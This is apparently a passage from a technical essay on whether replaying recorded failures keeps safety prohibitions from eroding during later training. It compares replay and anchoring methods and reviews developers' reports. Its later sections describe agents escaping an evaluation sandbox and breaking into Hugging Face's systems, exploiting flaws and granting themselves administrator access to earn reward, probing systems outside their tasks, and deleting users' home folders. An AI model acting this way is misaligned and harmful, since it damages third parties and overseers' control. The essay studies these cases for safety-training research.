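| Method | What the developer must store | Signal while the action stays suppressed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio-weighted stored negative | The full log and the recorded agent's token probabilities | A weak push at every replay, which grows if the action returns | Harmless steps in old logs can receive most of the penalty, and the logs may not cover other ways of doing the same harm |
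| Fresh attempts | A working copy of the situation and a way to score attempts | None, unless a group happens to contain an unsafe attempt | The action can become much more likely before training samples it |
| Stored negative among fresh attempts | The log, its token probabilities and the working copy | A weak push from the stored action in every mixed group | Standard clipping removes that push, leaving only rewards for safe attempts |
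| On-Policy Replay | Old prompts and a reliable scorer | Imitation of safe responses, with little effect on a rare action | A poor scorer lets the model rehearse its own mistakes |
| KL anchor on the policy's own samples | The safe model | Almost none if the dangerous situation is rare | A large change in one situation disappears in the average |
| KL anchor on stored situations | The safe model and the dangerous situations | Very little at first, growing as the action becomes more likely | It preserves the safe model's faults and may not protect situations missing from the store |
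| FRPO | Nothing for the later stage | None during the later stage | Long or conflicting later training can still wear the prohibition away |

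## What developers report doing in their own training

Developers of large language models describe some of their training in papers and in system cards, the safety-testing documents released with a model. Several add data to reinforcement learning or train safety and skills together. They report adding mostly ordinary text, good answers, or dangerous situations that the model must produce a new response to, rather than recorded disasters with a penalty.

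### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

An early and well-documented example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, trained a reward model on human rankings of answers, and then used PPO to raise the reward on prompts from its customers. The PPO stage made the model worse at several public tests, including translation and two tests of reading comprehension, SQuADv2 and DROP. To limit this loss, OpenAI added pretraining text to the PPO stage, which then maximised

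$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\ln\pi(x)\big]$$

The first part of the training objective is the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β = 0.02, that keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. The second part, weighted by γ = 27.8, trains the policy to predict text sampled at random from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI ran 256,000 episodes with eight pretraining examples for each, so about 89% of the examples were replay.

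The added text made the declines smaller on every public test, although the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation, SQuADv2 and DROP. Human evaluators liked its answers about as much as before. OpenAI also tried strengthening the anchor instead of adding text. This lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. Using GPT-3 itself as the anchor gave similar results. A likely reason is that the anchor's penalty applied only to customers' prompts, which seldom resembled the tests.

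This directly compares reinforcement learning with and without replay, but on skills that GPT-3 had learned from the replayed text. That text doesn't contain a prohibition that a model learns after pretraining, and imitating it could even pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

Deletion logs would not fit the same formula either. The developer would have to make γ negative to make the model avoid the logs instead of imitating them, and this would be naive off-policy REINFORCE, which has no stopping point. Eight replayed examples per episode would also be far too many, because with 400 logs and 200,000 episodes, each log would be used 4,000 times.

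### Safety data in Llama 2 and later models

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, varying how many examples it added from a set of about 100,000 safety examples. Safety data made up 0, 0.1, 1.1, 2.7, 5.3 and 10% of the total.

As Meta used more of the safety data, average safety improved and the most unsafe responses gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed the same. Meta suggests that helpfulness didn't fall because the models already had plenty of helpfulness data. The models also refused more harmless requests. With all the safety data, they wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and a much higher share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look harmful, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

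The disappearance of the most unsafe responses is encouraging, but Meta measured safety and helpfulness with its own reward models. Meta describes the test as part of its reinforcement learning stage, but each model started from the pretrained Llama 2 and was trained with the supervised fine-tuning recipe. Like the dose experiments of Bianchi and colleagues, the test therefore shows how much data it takes to teach safety rather than to preserve it.

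The right share also depends on the model's size. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that models with 8 billion parameters needed a higher proportion of safety data than models with 70 billion to reach comparable safety. Reducing the smaller models' unsafe answers without increasing false refusals was also harder. A share that works for a small model may therefore be too high for a much larger one.

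DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, instead did its safety training late. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning, then supervised fine-tuning on reasoning and other tasks. A second stage of reinforcement learning then trained the model to be helpful and harmless while continuing to improve its reasoning.

With this order, no long stage of task training follows the safety training, so a prohibition has less chance to fade. DeepSeek presents the last stage as a way to match human preferences, not as a remedy for forgetting. The order also does not protect the prohibition if another company later fine-tunes the model.

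### Recorded failures in the reward model

Developers can also keep recorded failures in the reward model's training data. For InstructGPT, people ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the reward model learned to score the preferred answers higher. The lower-ranked answers influenced PPO through the reward, but PPO never trained on them.

Adding catastrophic examples to the reward model's training data avoids staleness, because a bad answer is still bad after the policy changes. A developer could keep every deletion log in that data for years without needing an importance ratio. But the reward model only scores what the policy does, so it has no effect on a deletion that training never samples.

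Meta made wider use of recorded failures for Llama 2. More than 350 people tried to provoke unsafe answers. Meta used data from their attempts for fine-tuning and for what it calls model feedback training, which probably means training the reward models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and training.

Meta also retried the successful attacks on each new version of the model, which resisted 90% of them on average. This kind of test could reveal erosion because it repeats situations in which an earlier model failed. However, Meta had also trained on data from these exercises, so the 90% may overstate how well the models would handle new attacks. Meta does not report how much of the improvement came from the recorded failures.

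### Training coding agents not to destroy work

OpenAI's training for its coding agents resembles replaying situations more than replaying actions. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (*GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, 2025), and later GPT-5.3-Codex, with a simulated user who made conflicting edits.

On OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI introduced the test to check that the training had worked, but the models also differed in other ways. OpenAI does not give the number of tasks alongside the scores. If the test had 200 tasks, a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

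For later models, OpenAI also added instructions to be cautious. For example, it instructed GPT-5.3-Codex to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the new models to avoid overwriting data even when they aren't given these instructions. The table gives the models' scores on a test that deliberately places a user's changes and data in the agent's way.

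| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol, the largest of the new models, overwrote data in 17% of these difficult cases, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. Training may have replaced most of the effect of the cautious instructions, or Sol's greater autonomy may have made it less careful. OpenAI changed both the model and its approach to prompting, so the scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

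Sol and GPT-5.5 completed the task safely equally often, so Sol's extra overwriting did not bring a higher rate of safe success.

### What OpenAI did after the file deletions of July 2026

Some users of GPT-5.6 lost data in ordinary use. eWeek reports that a deletion command erased almost all of investor Matt Shumer's files after he gave the agent full access to his Mac.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, described the most common cause in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent was running with full access and without a sandbox or automatic review. It tried to redefine HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

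A log of this accident would be hard to use as a stored negative because deleting a temporary folder is normal, and that is apparently all the agent meant to do. If a developer penalised only the final command, the agent might learn to avoid harmless clean-up instead of learning not to reuse HOME. The penalty would also have to cover the reuse of HOME, or the agent would need a corrected example that used a different variable.

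An unsigned Daily News summary, *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, lists OpenAI's responses as reinforcement learning, instructions not to reuse system variables, and stricter checks on high-risk deletion commands. The summary is second-hand and gives no details of the training data, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its training and no evidence that it replayed the deletions. If OpenAI made all three changes, a fall in accidents would not show which one had worked.

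### What OpenAI did with records of the Hugging Face incident

A more serious incident left OpenAI with a large archive of failures. In July 2026, its agents escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for solutions to the evaluation's tasks.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company ran its automatic review system on recordings from the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also used what it had learned to improve its monitoring of the models' reasoning. According to its technical report, OpenAI studied the models' behaviour partly "to improve alignment training going forward", and reviewed millions of past rollouts. But in describing its new training, OpenAI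 does not say that it used recordings from the incident as training examples.

The training it does describe uses new situations and rewards:

- Graders that assess how an agent completed a task, and reward it for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.
- Environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions, even when they find exposed credentials.
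- Alignment reward models across reinforcement learning, so that safety continues to count in every task and training stage.
- More pretraining data about safety, including the risks of destructive actions and unauthorised access.

In the database example, the coding reward does not account for harm that the tests miss. The alignment reward models address part of this problem, because they would penalise a deletion that occurred during the coding stage. The new environments could make such mistakes more common in training, but only while the agent still makes them, which is the usual limit of training on fresh attempts.

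The technical report also shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen dangerous behaviour by rewarding it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a security flaw, copied the original and received a positive reward. In another, an agent gave itself administrator access to change the time on a social media post. OpenAI reports that cases like this also earned rewards. During part of one training run, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks.

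In this incident, the agents took the unwanted actions and the reward encouraged them, unlike cases where an action that training never samples gradually returns. Replayed negatives would have had to work against the reward, so correcting the reward is the more direct remedy. The incident also isn't clear evidence that the agents had forgotten an earlier lesson, because OpenAI says research models often lack the safeguards of its public products, including some of the safety training.

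Average rates could also have hidden part of the problem. In one training run that contributed to the model behind the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

The recordings could be especially useful as preference data because some agents that found the group's message board joined the attack, while others recognised it as unethical and declined. A developer could pair these reactions as the rejected and chosen responses to similar situations, without having to invent a safe alternative. OpenAI does not say it has done this.

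### Why these reports cannot show whether replay works

The table compares the main cases. A published comparison is only useful here if the models differ in the added training and little else.

| Case | What the developer added | Stage | Share | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Random pretraining text | PPO | About 89% of examples | With and without the text |
| Llama 2 | Safety examples | Supervised fine-tuning recipe | 0 to 10% of examples | Six amounts |
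| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Conflicting edits, with a reward for leaving them in place | Reinforcement learning | Not given | Earlier models only |
| GPT-5.6 | Training to avoid overwriting without extra instructions | Not specified | Not given | GPT-5.5 only |
| OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident | Safety data, graders and new environments | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | Not given | None given |

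Only the two oldest cases isolate the effect of the added data, and neither tests whether a prohibition survives later training. The recent cases concern agents that can destroy real data, but OpenAI compares finished models that differ in many ways. A much better test would train the same coding agent twice, once with the conflicting edits and once without, and report the number of tasks as well as the scores. Training would also have to continue long enough after the safety training to show whether the prohibition erodes.

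The lack of any mention of replayed negatives is only weak evidence that developers do not use them. System cards mainly report test results and usually describe training in a few sentences. OpenAI's statement that it is expanding its training data against harmful agent behaviour could mean recorded failures with penalties, corrected versions of them, or new examples. Meta mentions its use of recorded attacks for Llama 2 in only part of one sentence in a long paper, and a developer that replayed deletion logs could easily have not mentioned it.
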